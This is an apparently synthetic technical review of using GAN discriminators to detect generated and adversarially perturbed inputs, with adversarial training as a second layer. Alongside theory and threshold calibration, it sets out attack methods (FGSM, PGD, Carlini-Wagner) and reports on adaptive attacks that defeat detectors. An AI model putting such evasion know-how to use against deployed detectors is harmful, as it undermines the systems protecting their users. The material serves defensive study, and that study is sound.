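# GAN Discriminators as Detectors of Generated and Adversarial Inputs, with Adversarial Training as a Second Layer

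## The defence and the inputs it is meant to stop

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. The generator produces imitations of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real examples and imitations and estimates which are real. Most people who train a GAN want the generator and discard the discriminator afterwards. But a trained discriminator might be useful for defence because it was trained specifically to tell real data from fake. The defence described here places it in front of a classifier (a network that assigns labels to inputs), where it rejects anything that looks generated or tampered with. Adversarial training adds a second layer by training the classifier, and sometimes the discriminator too, on inputs altered to cause mistakes, which makes them harder to fool.

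### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator $G$ receives a vector of random numbers $z$ and returns a synthetic sample $G(z)$, for instance an image. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample $x$, real or synthetic, and returns a single number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. Both networks train on the same quantity, $V$, in opposite directions:

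$$\min_G \max_D V, \qquad V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]}_{\text{real data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]}_{\text{imitations}}$$

The first term is an average over real data and is highest when the discriminator scores real samples near 1. The second is an average over imitations and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum towards its upper limit of zero. The generator affects only the second term, which it learns to lower by making samples that score higher.

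In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator gets one or more updates on a batch of real samples and a batch of imitations, then the generator gets one update on fresh noise. Goodfellow and colleagues also found it better to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$. Early imitations are so crude that the discriminator's output for them is close to 0, where the original term gives the generator almost no gradient to learn from. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with each side improving until nobody can tell the fakes from the real notes. In theory, training ends with $D$ returning 1/2 for every input, which would make the discriminator useless as a detector.

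People who keep the discriminator after training use it mostly for anomaly detection, the search for observations that depart sharply from what a system normally produces. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use a GAN trained on normal data. The first uses the generator to reconstruct the test input as well as possible and treats a large reconstruction error as a warning. The second feeds the test input directly to the discriminator and flags a low score. The second method needs less computation because it takes a single pass through one network, and it is the way a retained discriminator is used.

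The detector also needs no examples of attacks. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a detector trained on known attacks may miss unknown ones, whereas a GAN models only clean data. This is an advantage if the detector's score responds to the differences between attacks and clean inputs.

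### Generated inputs and perturbed inputs

A generated input is one that a generative model produced entirely. A familiar example is a synthetic face submitted to an identity check, but generated inputs need not be images. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of GANs in that field, notes that they can also synthesize deceptive network traffic and adversarial wireless signals, so a monitoring system might receive readings that no sensor took. A generated input can do harm without confusing the classifier, which may label a synthetic face correctly even though no such person was in front of the camera.

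An attacker makes a perturbed input, usually called an adversarial example, by slightly changing a real photograph so that the classifier misclassifies it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes a human annotator in its definition. If $f_1$ is the classifier and $f_2$ is the annotator, then $x^*$ is an adversarial version of $x$ when $f_1(x) \neq f_1(x^*)$, $f_2(x) = f_2(x^*)$, and the two inputs are a small distance apart in the space of features that the human perceives.

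Detecting generated inputs and detecting perturbed ones are very different jobs for a discriminator. GAN training gives it a huge number of generated inputs, though all from one generator, and no perturbed inputs. A perturbed photograph is also still a photograph in nearly every respect. Wang and colleagues report that an ordinary discriminator often fails to detect the perturbation, so they built a version that also takes the predicted class into account. *EVAX* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on computer processors, uses a GAN to produce training data but rules out the discriminator as the detector. Its discriminator separates seen attacks from generated ones, which does not establish whether a program is suspicious.

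An input can be both generated and adversarial. *AEGIS* (2026), a detection framework for vision sensors, mentions AdvGAN, an attack system that produces adversarial inputs and uses a discriminator to keep them looking realistic.

### Perturbation budgets and three attacks

An attacker with no limits could swap the photograph for a different one, and a changed answer from the classifier would not be an error. Research on perturbed inputs therefore sets a perturbation budget, written ε. In the usual form, given by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an altered input $x'$ counts only if its distance from the original $x$ is at most ε. The distance is normally measured with one of three norms. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values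 change. A common $L_\infty$ budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

An attack budget can't be interpreted without its norm. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. The detector is a second classifier that checks the first, with no GAN involved. Among attacked images that fooled the first classifier, about 57% also got past the detector at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and about 96% did so in a different attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0. The attack method changed along with the norm, so the gap can't be attributed to the budget alone. But the $L_2$ budget did allow considerably larger changes, since moving all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of only about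 1.7.

Norms also represent real threats only crudely. An attacker who disguises malware cares whether the program still runs, not how many bytes have changed. Carlini and colleagues accept this but still support norm budgets, arguing that a defence that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

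$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss (the training error) of a classifier with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by exactly ε. To make the classifier predict a chosen wrong label, the attacker instead subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of that label's loss.

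"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the damage from such small changes to the way they add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$ while ε stays fixed, and $n$ runs into the thousands for even a small image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ε = 0.007 was enough to change a network's answer, and that is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ε = 0.25 led one network to misread 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%. That is a large change, but MNIST images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

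Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, so a pixel value that starts at its original setting and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Later steps can still adjust other values because the attack recomputes the gradient each time.

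Attackers often repeat PGD from random starting points inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has since become the standard benchmark. Much adversarial training also uses PGD to generate the altered inputs.

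*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduces the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier give the label the attacker wants, with no fixed perturbation budget. It minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives that label. A search sets the constant $c$, and a further parameter, κ, lets the attacker require a more confident mistake, which takes a larger perturbation.

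### What the attacker knows

As written, all three attacks need the gradient of the model under attack. An attacker who has the classifier's gradient but does not know about the detector will not design the attack to evade the detector. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to.

| Attack | Knowledge of the base classifier | Knowledge of the detector |
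|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Little or none; can send queries | Little or none |
| Grey-box | Complete | None |
| White-box | Complete | Complete, including the threshold |

The grey-box row follows Wang and colleagues, who use that setting for most of their tests, but terminology varies between sources. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, applies "gray-box" to any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) calls the grey-box attacker "zero-knowledge" and the white-box attacker "perfect-knowledge". It adds an attacker in between, who knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have it, and so trains a substitute to practise on.

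An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its white-box category, but white-box describes only the attacker's access. A researcher can have every parameter of a defence and still run a stock attack on default settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a test proves little. A defence may scramble the gradients so that the stock attack fails to find harmful inputs that a better search could find.

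In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods, including a separate network trained to tell clean MNIST digits from attacked ones. This detector caught 98% of attacks aimed at the classifier alone. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than an undefended classifier required. A defence may still be weak even if its designers report testing it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had attempted one.

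Carlini and colleagues therefore tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows the whole design, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. This seems right for perturbed inputs, since anyone who computes a worst-case perturbation is already making a deliberate effort. The case is a little weaker for generated inputs, because many synthetic faces come from people with no particular detector in mind, and a grey-box result is still some evidence of how well a detector catches those faces.

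### One image through both layers

Suppose somebody sends a photograph of a cat to a CIFAR-10 classifier, having perturbed it so that an ordinary classifier would answer "dog". The image goes first to the retained discriminator, which returns a score $D(x)$. The system compares the score with a threshold τ, which the defender has chosen beforehand using clean images, for instance so that about 5% of them fall below it. If the score is lower than τ, the system rejects the image. It can then answer "don't know", or hand the image to some slower and more careful procedure. Otherwise the image goes on to the base classifier $f$, which supplies the label:

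$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } D(x) < \tau \\ f(x) & \text{if } D(x) \geq \tau \end{cases}$$

The base classifier is adversarially trained, so it may still label the image "cat" even if the perturbation gets past the discriminator. The attack succeeds only when the image scores at least τ and the classifier mislabels it. The system defeat rate is the share of attacked inputs that meet both conditions.

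The defence can also cause errors on unaltered images. The discriminator may reject an ordinary photograph of a cat, or the classifier may mislabel it because adversarial training has lowered its accuracy on clean images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists that loss among the drawbacks of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models and weak protection against attacks of a different type, but also counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up in adaptive tests. The discriminator also adds a delay, since every input needs an extra pass through a network, as *Shapes are not enough* (2026) notes of a similar detector-first arrangement. The delay is small in the system of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

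Adversarially training the classifier does not help against wholly generated images, because the classifier labels what an image shows, not where it came from. If a generated image of a cat passes the discriminator, the classifier will probably label it a cat, which is correct, and the fake will be accepted. The discriminator is therefore the only defence against generated inputs, and adversarial training can help only if the defender applies it to the discriminator itself.

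Whether the defence is worth building depends first on whether the discriminator's score separates good inputs from bad ones, even though GAN training covered only one generator's output and no perturbed inputs. It also depends on whether the second layer, adversarial training, still helps when the attacker knows both layers. If the layers failed independently, their failure rates would multiply, and two mediocre layers could make a decent defence. But a white-box attacker can search directly for inputs that defeat both at once, so their failures may not be independent.

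## What a discriminator's score measures

The detector rejects an input when $D(x)$ falls below a threshold. In theory, the score compares how likely the input is under the real data with how likely it is under one particular generator. It does not measure how unusual the input is, so an input that neither source would normally produce can score high or low.

### A ratio of two densities

Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the density of the real data at $x$ (roughly, how often real inputs fall near $x$), and let $p_g(x)$ be the density of the generator's output. For a fixed generator, the GAN objective is an integral over all possible inputs:

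$$V = \int \left[\, p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log\left(1 - D(x)\right) \right] dx$$

Goodfellow and colleagues maximise this one point at a time. At any given $x$ the two densities are fixed numbers, $a$ and $b$, so the problem is to choose a score $y$ between 0 and 1 that makes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ as large as possible. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. It is positive below that point and negative above it, so the point is a maximum. Repeating this at every $x$ gives the optimal discriminator:

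$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

This is the probability that $x$ is real, given that it came from an even mixture of real and generated inputs. The derivation assumes that the score at each input can take any value independently of the others. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, states this idealisation explicitly. A real network's parameters each affect its scores on many inputs, so training can only approximate $D^*$.

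The logit, $\log\left(D/(1-D)\right)$, is the number that a standard discriminator computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. Substituting $D^*$ gives

$$\log \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

The logit is therefore the logarithm of a density ratio. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) treats training a discriminator as a way to estimate this ratio without estimating either density.

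A one-dimensional example shows the effect on a detector. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, N(0,1), and a slightly inaccurate generator produces N(1,1). The log-density of the real data is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, and that of the generated data is $-(x-1)^2/2$ plus the same constant. Subtracting the second from the first gives a logit of $1/2 - x$.

| Input $x$ | Real density | Generated density | Logit | Score $D^*(x)$ |
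|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.00013 | 0.0000015 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.0044 | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The inputs 4 and −4 are equally improbable as real data, but the discriminator gives 4 a score of about 0.03 and −4 a score of about 0.99. The input −4 also scores higher than 0, the most typical real value. The generator's errors lie to the right, so the discriminator gives low scores to inputs on the right and higher scores to inputs further left.

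No score is better than $D^*$ at telling real data from this particular generator's output. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test on the likelihood ratio is the most powerful way to decide between two known sources. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses a ratio that is exactly twice $D^*$ to help identify the attributes on which generated faces differ from real ones.

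Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder, because nobody has a sample of everything that might turn up. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a reference set of stand-in outliers in place of the unknown source. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses a cleaned set of 300,000 small images, and an image scores low if it fits that set better than it fits the training data. A different reference set could reverse the result for the same image. For a retained discriminator, the reference set is whatever its generator produced during training.

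A defender might instead estimate $p_{\text{data}}$ alone, as a direct measure of how unusual an input is, and reject inputs where the density is low. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this can fail even with an exact density, because the density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale, for example, can change which images have the lowest density. The ratio of $p_{\text{data}}$ to the generator's density stays the same, since a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, but it still only compares the data with one generator.

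### The paradox of perfect training

Training moves $p_g$ towards $p_{\text{data}}$, which shrinks the difference the discriminator measures. If the two densities become equal, $D^*$ is 1/2 for every input that either source can produce, so its score cannot separate generated inputs from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the global optimum of the game, where $V$ equals $-\log 4$, about −1.39.

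Once a GAN's generator matches the data, the ideal discriminator gives every input the same score. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) calls this a degenerate uniform solution. It also occurs in energy-based GANs, an earlier design whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The paper proposes a training objective under which the ideal discriminator stays informative even after the generator matches the data. An ordinary GAN lacks this objective, so its discriminator should become a worse detector as the generator improves.

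In practice, discriminators often separate anomalies from normal data. Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, attribute this partly to imperfect generators. A generator of clothing images might produce shirts with asymmetrical sleeves. The discriminator learns to score these low and may then score a real anomaly low for similar reasons. If this is right, the detector depends on the generator's mistakes and works only on anomalies that resemble them.

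Generators fall short of the ideal. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) froze a generator after 25 rounds of training, when its samples already looked very good, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. Memorisation of the training images might explain some of that accuracy, but it is still far above the 50% that theory predicts at equilibrium.

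The features in a discriminator's hidden layers may distinguish anomalies even when its final score doesn't. Three of the four detectors that Han and colleagues tested compare the discriminator's last hidden layer for an input with the same layer for a reconstruction of that input. On CIFAR-10, with one class held back as the anomaly, these three had average AUROCs of 0.46, 0.61 and 0.73. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing. Combining several generators and discriminators raised the averages to 0.54, 0.69 and 0.87. These detectors also use the reconstruction error, so we can't tell from these results how much the discriminator's features contribute.

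Kong and Ramanan (2021) report in *OpenGAN* that earlier attempts to detect unfamiliar classes with the discriminator's own score mostly worked poorly, and they suspect unstable training was the cause. Their own discriminators did well when they used some real outliers to choose among saved versions. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a discriminator that worked on features from a trained classifier reached an AUROC of 0.907, against 0.795 for one that worked on raw pixels. Those features came from the classifier and not from GAN training, so this only indirectly supports the idea that discriminators learn useful features by themselves.

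### Inputs that neither source produces

The formula for $D^*$ has $p_{\text{data}} + p_g$ in the denominator, so it becomes 0/0 where both densities are zero. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator need not be defined there. Such inputs add nothing to $V$, so a discriminator that scores them all 0.01 and one that scores them all 0.99 can both be optimal. A trained network still returns a number for such an input, but that number depends on how the network extrapolates.

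Much the same is true where the densities are tiny but not zero. Only about 3 in 100,000 draws from N(0,1) fall below −4, so a training set of 10,000 real values would probably contain none. If it contains none, the score of 0.99 at −4 is also an extrapolation. Extrapolating is easy in this example because the logit is a straight line, but there is no reason to expect such a simple logit for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

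Perturbed inputs may well lie in these regions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats slightly perturbed images as falling outside the set of regular images. A camera would almost never produce the exact pattern an attack adds, and nothing in the training of a GAN's generator pushes it to produce that pattern either.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, Santhanam and Grnarova (2018) built a detector on the argument that perturbed images lie off the data manifold, the thin set of pixel combinations that real data occupy, and that the discriminator gives high scores on the manifold. High scores on the manifold don't imply low scores off it. In their own toy experiment, on data from a mixture of two Gaussians, the discriminator also gave high scores in places where it had seen neither real nor generated samples.

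They recognise the gap and measure the scores of perturbed images. Across five attacks and four image datasets, perturbed images tended to score lower than real validation images. This is decent evidence that networks often extrapolate in a helpful direction, at least for those attacks. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. Since training leaves the score unconstrained on such images, an attacker who can compute it may be able to find perturbed images that score high.

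### Scores that are not probabilities

The log-ratio interpretation relies on the original GAN objective, and many later GANs use a different one. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator with a network they call a critic, which outputs any real number. Their objective is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. A duality theorem gives the same distance in terms of a critic $f$:

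$$W = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[f(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[f(x)\right], \qquad |f(x) - f(x')| \leq \|x - x'\|$$

The condition on the right makes $f$ "1-Lipschitz", meaning that the scores of two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between them. Without a limit of this kind, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives a simple example. If all the real data sit at 0 and all the generated data sit at some positive number $t$, then $f(x) = -x$ is an optimal critic, and the gap between its average scores on the two sets is $t$. Adding 100 to every score would leave the gap unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own, and no score is a fixed reference point as 1/2 is for a probability. The scale is arbitrary too. Arjovsky and colleagues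 limit the critic's slope by keeping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which bounds the slope by a constant that need not be 1. A defender can only interpret a critic's score by comparing it with the scores of known clean inputs.

An unbounded score does not fix the problem in the two-Gaussian example. The best critic for N(0,1) against N(1,1) is $-x$ plus any constant, which has the same slope as the logit $1/2 - x$, so it still scores −4 higher than any typical real value. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained both kinds of network to separate two Gaussians, the discriminator's output saturated at the extremes, while the critic's became a straight line.

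A critic does come somewhat closer to measuring unusualness in one respect. Han and colleagues prove that, wherever the generator produces samples, the ideal critic has the form

$$D^*(x) = \max_i \left[ D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\| \right]$$

where the $x_i$ are the training samples. The score falls as an input moves away from the training data. Outside the training set and the generator's range, the objective again leaves the score open, although the Lipschitz condition stops it from straying far from the scores of nearby points.

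The same condition limits how much a perturbation can change the score. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image allows a change of up to about 1.7 in $L_2$ distance, so it can move the score of a critic that is 1-Lipschitz in that norm by at most about 1.7. This prevents an attacker from raising the score by much, but it also means that the attack may barely lower the score and so be hard to detect. Real critics satisfy the condition only roughly. Arjovsky and colleagues, who used weight clipping to enforce it, call this a "clearly terrible way" to do so.

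*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, an image generator whose discriminator also gives an unbounded score but is trained with a hinge loss rather than as a Wasserstein critic. The hinge loss penalises real images that score below 1 and generated images that score above −1. Between those limits, the expected penalty at any $x$ changes linearly with the score, so the ideal score is 1 where real data are denser and −1 where generated data are denser. Such a score would indicate which source is likelier but not by how much.

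### Memorised training images

The derivation of $D^*$ uses the true densities, whereas a discriminator trains on a finite set of real images. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) point out in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* that, with probability 1, a finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated ones have no member in common, even when the two distributions are identical. A large enough network can therefore score every training image at 1 and every generated image at 0. The original objective pushes it towards these scores and away from the theoretical optimum of 1/2. This also resolves the paradox, but it doesn't help a defender, because the network separates the images it has memorised from everything else, including new real images.

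BigGAN's discriminator seems to do this on a large scale. Brock and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and found that its accuracy was above 98% on the training images but only 50–55% on validation images it had never seen, whichever method they used to regularize it. All the validation images are real, so the discriminator classified 45–50% of new real photographs as generated. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so a small dataset can't be the whole explanation. Brock and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because they think the discriminator's job is to give the generator a useful training signal, but it is a serious fault in a discriminator used as a defence.

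The problem gets worse with less data. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's training accuracy rose to nearly 100%, while its validation accuracy fell below 30%, much worse than random guessing. Even with all of CIFAR-10, the gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing throughout training.

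Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, observed the same drift in the scores themselves. As the discriminator overfits, held-out real images start to score like generated ones. They measure this with the ratio

$$r_v = \frac{t - v}{t - g}$$

where $t$, $v$ and $g$ are the average scores of training, validation and generated images. The ratio is 0 when new real images score like training images, and 1 when they score like generated images.

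The gap is large enough to be a privacy risk. In *LOGAN*, Hayes, Melis and colleagues (2017) used the discriminator to recognise which inputs had been in a GAN's training set. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) reports that a simpler discriminator makes such attacks less successful on MNIST but doesn't stop them completely.

A defender who measures the false alarm rate, the share of clean real inputs that the detector rejects, on the GAN's own training images will therefore underestimate it. If a system used BigGAN's discriminator and rejected whatever it classified as generated, it would reject fewer than 2% of the training images but nearly half of all new real ones. Setting the threshold on held-out images gives an accurate rate, but doesn't make the discriminator better at telling real images from generated ones. The threshold has to drop until most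 new real images pass, and any generated images that score in the same range will then pass too. When $r_v$ is close to 1, new real images and generated images have nearly the same average score, so a threshold will probably do little to separate them.

Augmentation reduces the memorisation by showing the discriminator randomly shifted, recoloured or partly masked copies of the images. Karras and colleagues adjust the amount of augmentation during training and report that overfitting no longer occurs, whatever the size of the training set. But *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) reports that, with 1,000 face photographs, a discriminator trained by their method still did poorly on validation images, and one built on features from pretrained vision networks did better.

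Training on augmented images can also leave a discriminator poor at detecting plain generated ones. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the discriminator trained only on augmented images, real and generated, while the generator trained on feedback about plain ones. The discriminator classified the augmented images with over 90% accuracy but recognised fewer than 10% of the plain generated images. A defender who keeps a discriminator would need to test it on inputs in the form in which they will arrive.

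Thanh-Tung and colleagues address memorisation by adding a penalty to the training objective for steep changes in the score along paths between generated and real samples. The penalty pushes the discriminator towards the optimal discriminator $D^*$, which should reduce false alarms on new real images. But $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere once the generator is perfect, so a discriminator trained this way will detect less as the generator gets closer to the data.

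## Thresholds and reported accuracy

Classifying an input by its discriminator score requires a threshold, and the same scores can give very different accuracies at different thresholds. Published results also differ in the share of test inputs that were generated or adversarial, which changes some metrics a lot and others not at all.

### The metrics

Each test input is either clean or bad (generated or perturbed), and the detector either accepts or rejects it. The detection rate $r$ is the share of bad inputs that it rejects, and the false alarm rate $q$ is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that it handles correctly. Precision is the share of its rejections that really are bad inputs. If a fraction $\pi$ of the inputs are bad, then

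$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-q), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}$$

The earlier one-dimensional example had real data from N(0,1), generated data from N(1,1) and an ideal discriminator. Here is how that discriminator does at four thresholds:

| Threshold on $D(x)$ | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, 50% generated | Accuracy, 1% generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
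| 0.75 | 94.5% | 72.5% | 61.0% | 28.1% |
| 0.50 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.24 | 25.7% | 4.9% | 60.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.10 | 4.5% | 0.3% | 52.1% | 98.7% |

When half the inputs are generated, a threshold of 0.5 gives the best accuracy. When only 1% are generated, a threshold of 0.1 gives 98.7% accuracy, slightly below the 99% from accepting every input as real, and the detector catches fewer than 5% of the generated inputs.

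AUROC, the ranking probability used earlier, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and it is 0.76 in the example. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) preferred AUROC for testing individual detectors because they found it more stable than rates at a single threshold.

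But a working detector runs at a single threshold, and much of the area under the curve comes from false alarm rates too high to use in practice. Partial AUROC counts only the area up to a chosen maximum false alarm rate. Dividing that area by the maximum gives the average detection rate over the range. For false alarm rates up to 5%, this average is about 0.16 in the example, compared with 0.025 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Wang and colleagues report a partial AUROC for their class-conditional detector.

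Work on intrusion detection often uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. Like precision, F1 depends on the share of inputs that are bad. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.95 when half the inputs are bad and about 0.28 when 1% are. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) shows that researchers can raise F1 by adding anomalies to the test set.

None of these metrics covers the classifier behind the detector, so Yin and colleagues use the system defeat rate to evaluate the whole system. They call it the false positive rate because a "positive" in their paper is a natural image. Most papers on intrusion detection use "positive" for an attack, so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors.

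### The default of 0.5

For an ideal discriminator, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of errors when half the inputs come from its own generator. In real traffic, the split is rarely even. If one input in a thousand is generated, the threshold with the fewest errors is 0.001, because an input is more likely to be fake than real only when its generated density is more than 999 times its real density. This assumes that a missed fake and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed fake is 999 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.5 again.

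The default threshold of 0.5 can also fail on unfamiliar fakes. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan et al., 2026) examined nine detectors of AI-generated images, most of which were not GAN discriminators. The detectors tended to label fakes from generators they hadn't trained on as real, because those fakes scored closer to real images. The scores often still separated real from fake images, but the best threshold was no longer 0.5.

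For perturbed inputs, 0.5 has little justification even in theory, and for a Wasserstein critic's scores it has no meaning at all.

### A quantile of clean scores

A defender can instead score some clean images that the GAN never trained on and set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 5%, falls below it. This requires no examples of attacks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an exact version of the rule. Given $n$ held-out clean images $X_1, \dots, X_n$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

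$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : D(X_i) \leq D(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector rejects $x$ when $u(x) \leq \alpha$, where α is the false alarm rate the defender will tolerate. With 999 held-out images and α = 0.05, it rejects an input if at most 49 of those images score at or below it. If the input is clean and comes from the same source as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 50 and being rejected, however good the discriminator is.

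The rule also limits how low a defender can set the false alarm rate. With $n$ held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 images and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. With 999 images and a 5% target, the true false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 99 images, the rate's standard deviation is about 2 percentage points, so an unlucky defender could easily end up at 8%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it lowers the detection rate somewhat.

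The rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the held-out images together with new clean inputs would not change their joint distribution. The GAN's own training images violate this, because a discriminator that has memorised them scores them too high. A change of camera or compression can too. Using *REALIS*, a benchmark of 1.43 million real and generated images, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that even mild processing made detectors much worse, largely because they rejected more real images.

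The average can also hide differences between kinds of image. At a fixed threshold, 16 detectors in the same benchmark rejected 8.8% of the real images with the lowest aesthetic ratings and 16.0% of those with the highest. A defender who set the threshold using ordinary snapshots might therefore reject too many professional photographs.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration set tend to make the rule too cautious, so it misses more outliers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration images are fakes with the lowest scores. A threshold at the 50th lowest score, meant to reject 5% of clean images, then rejects only about 3%. If the fakes score higher than clean images, they can instead push the false alarm rate above its target.

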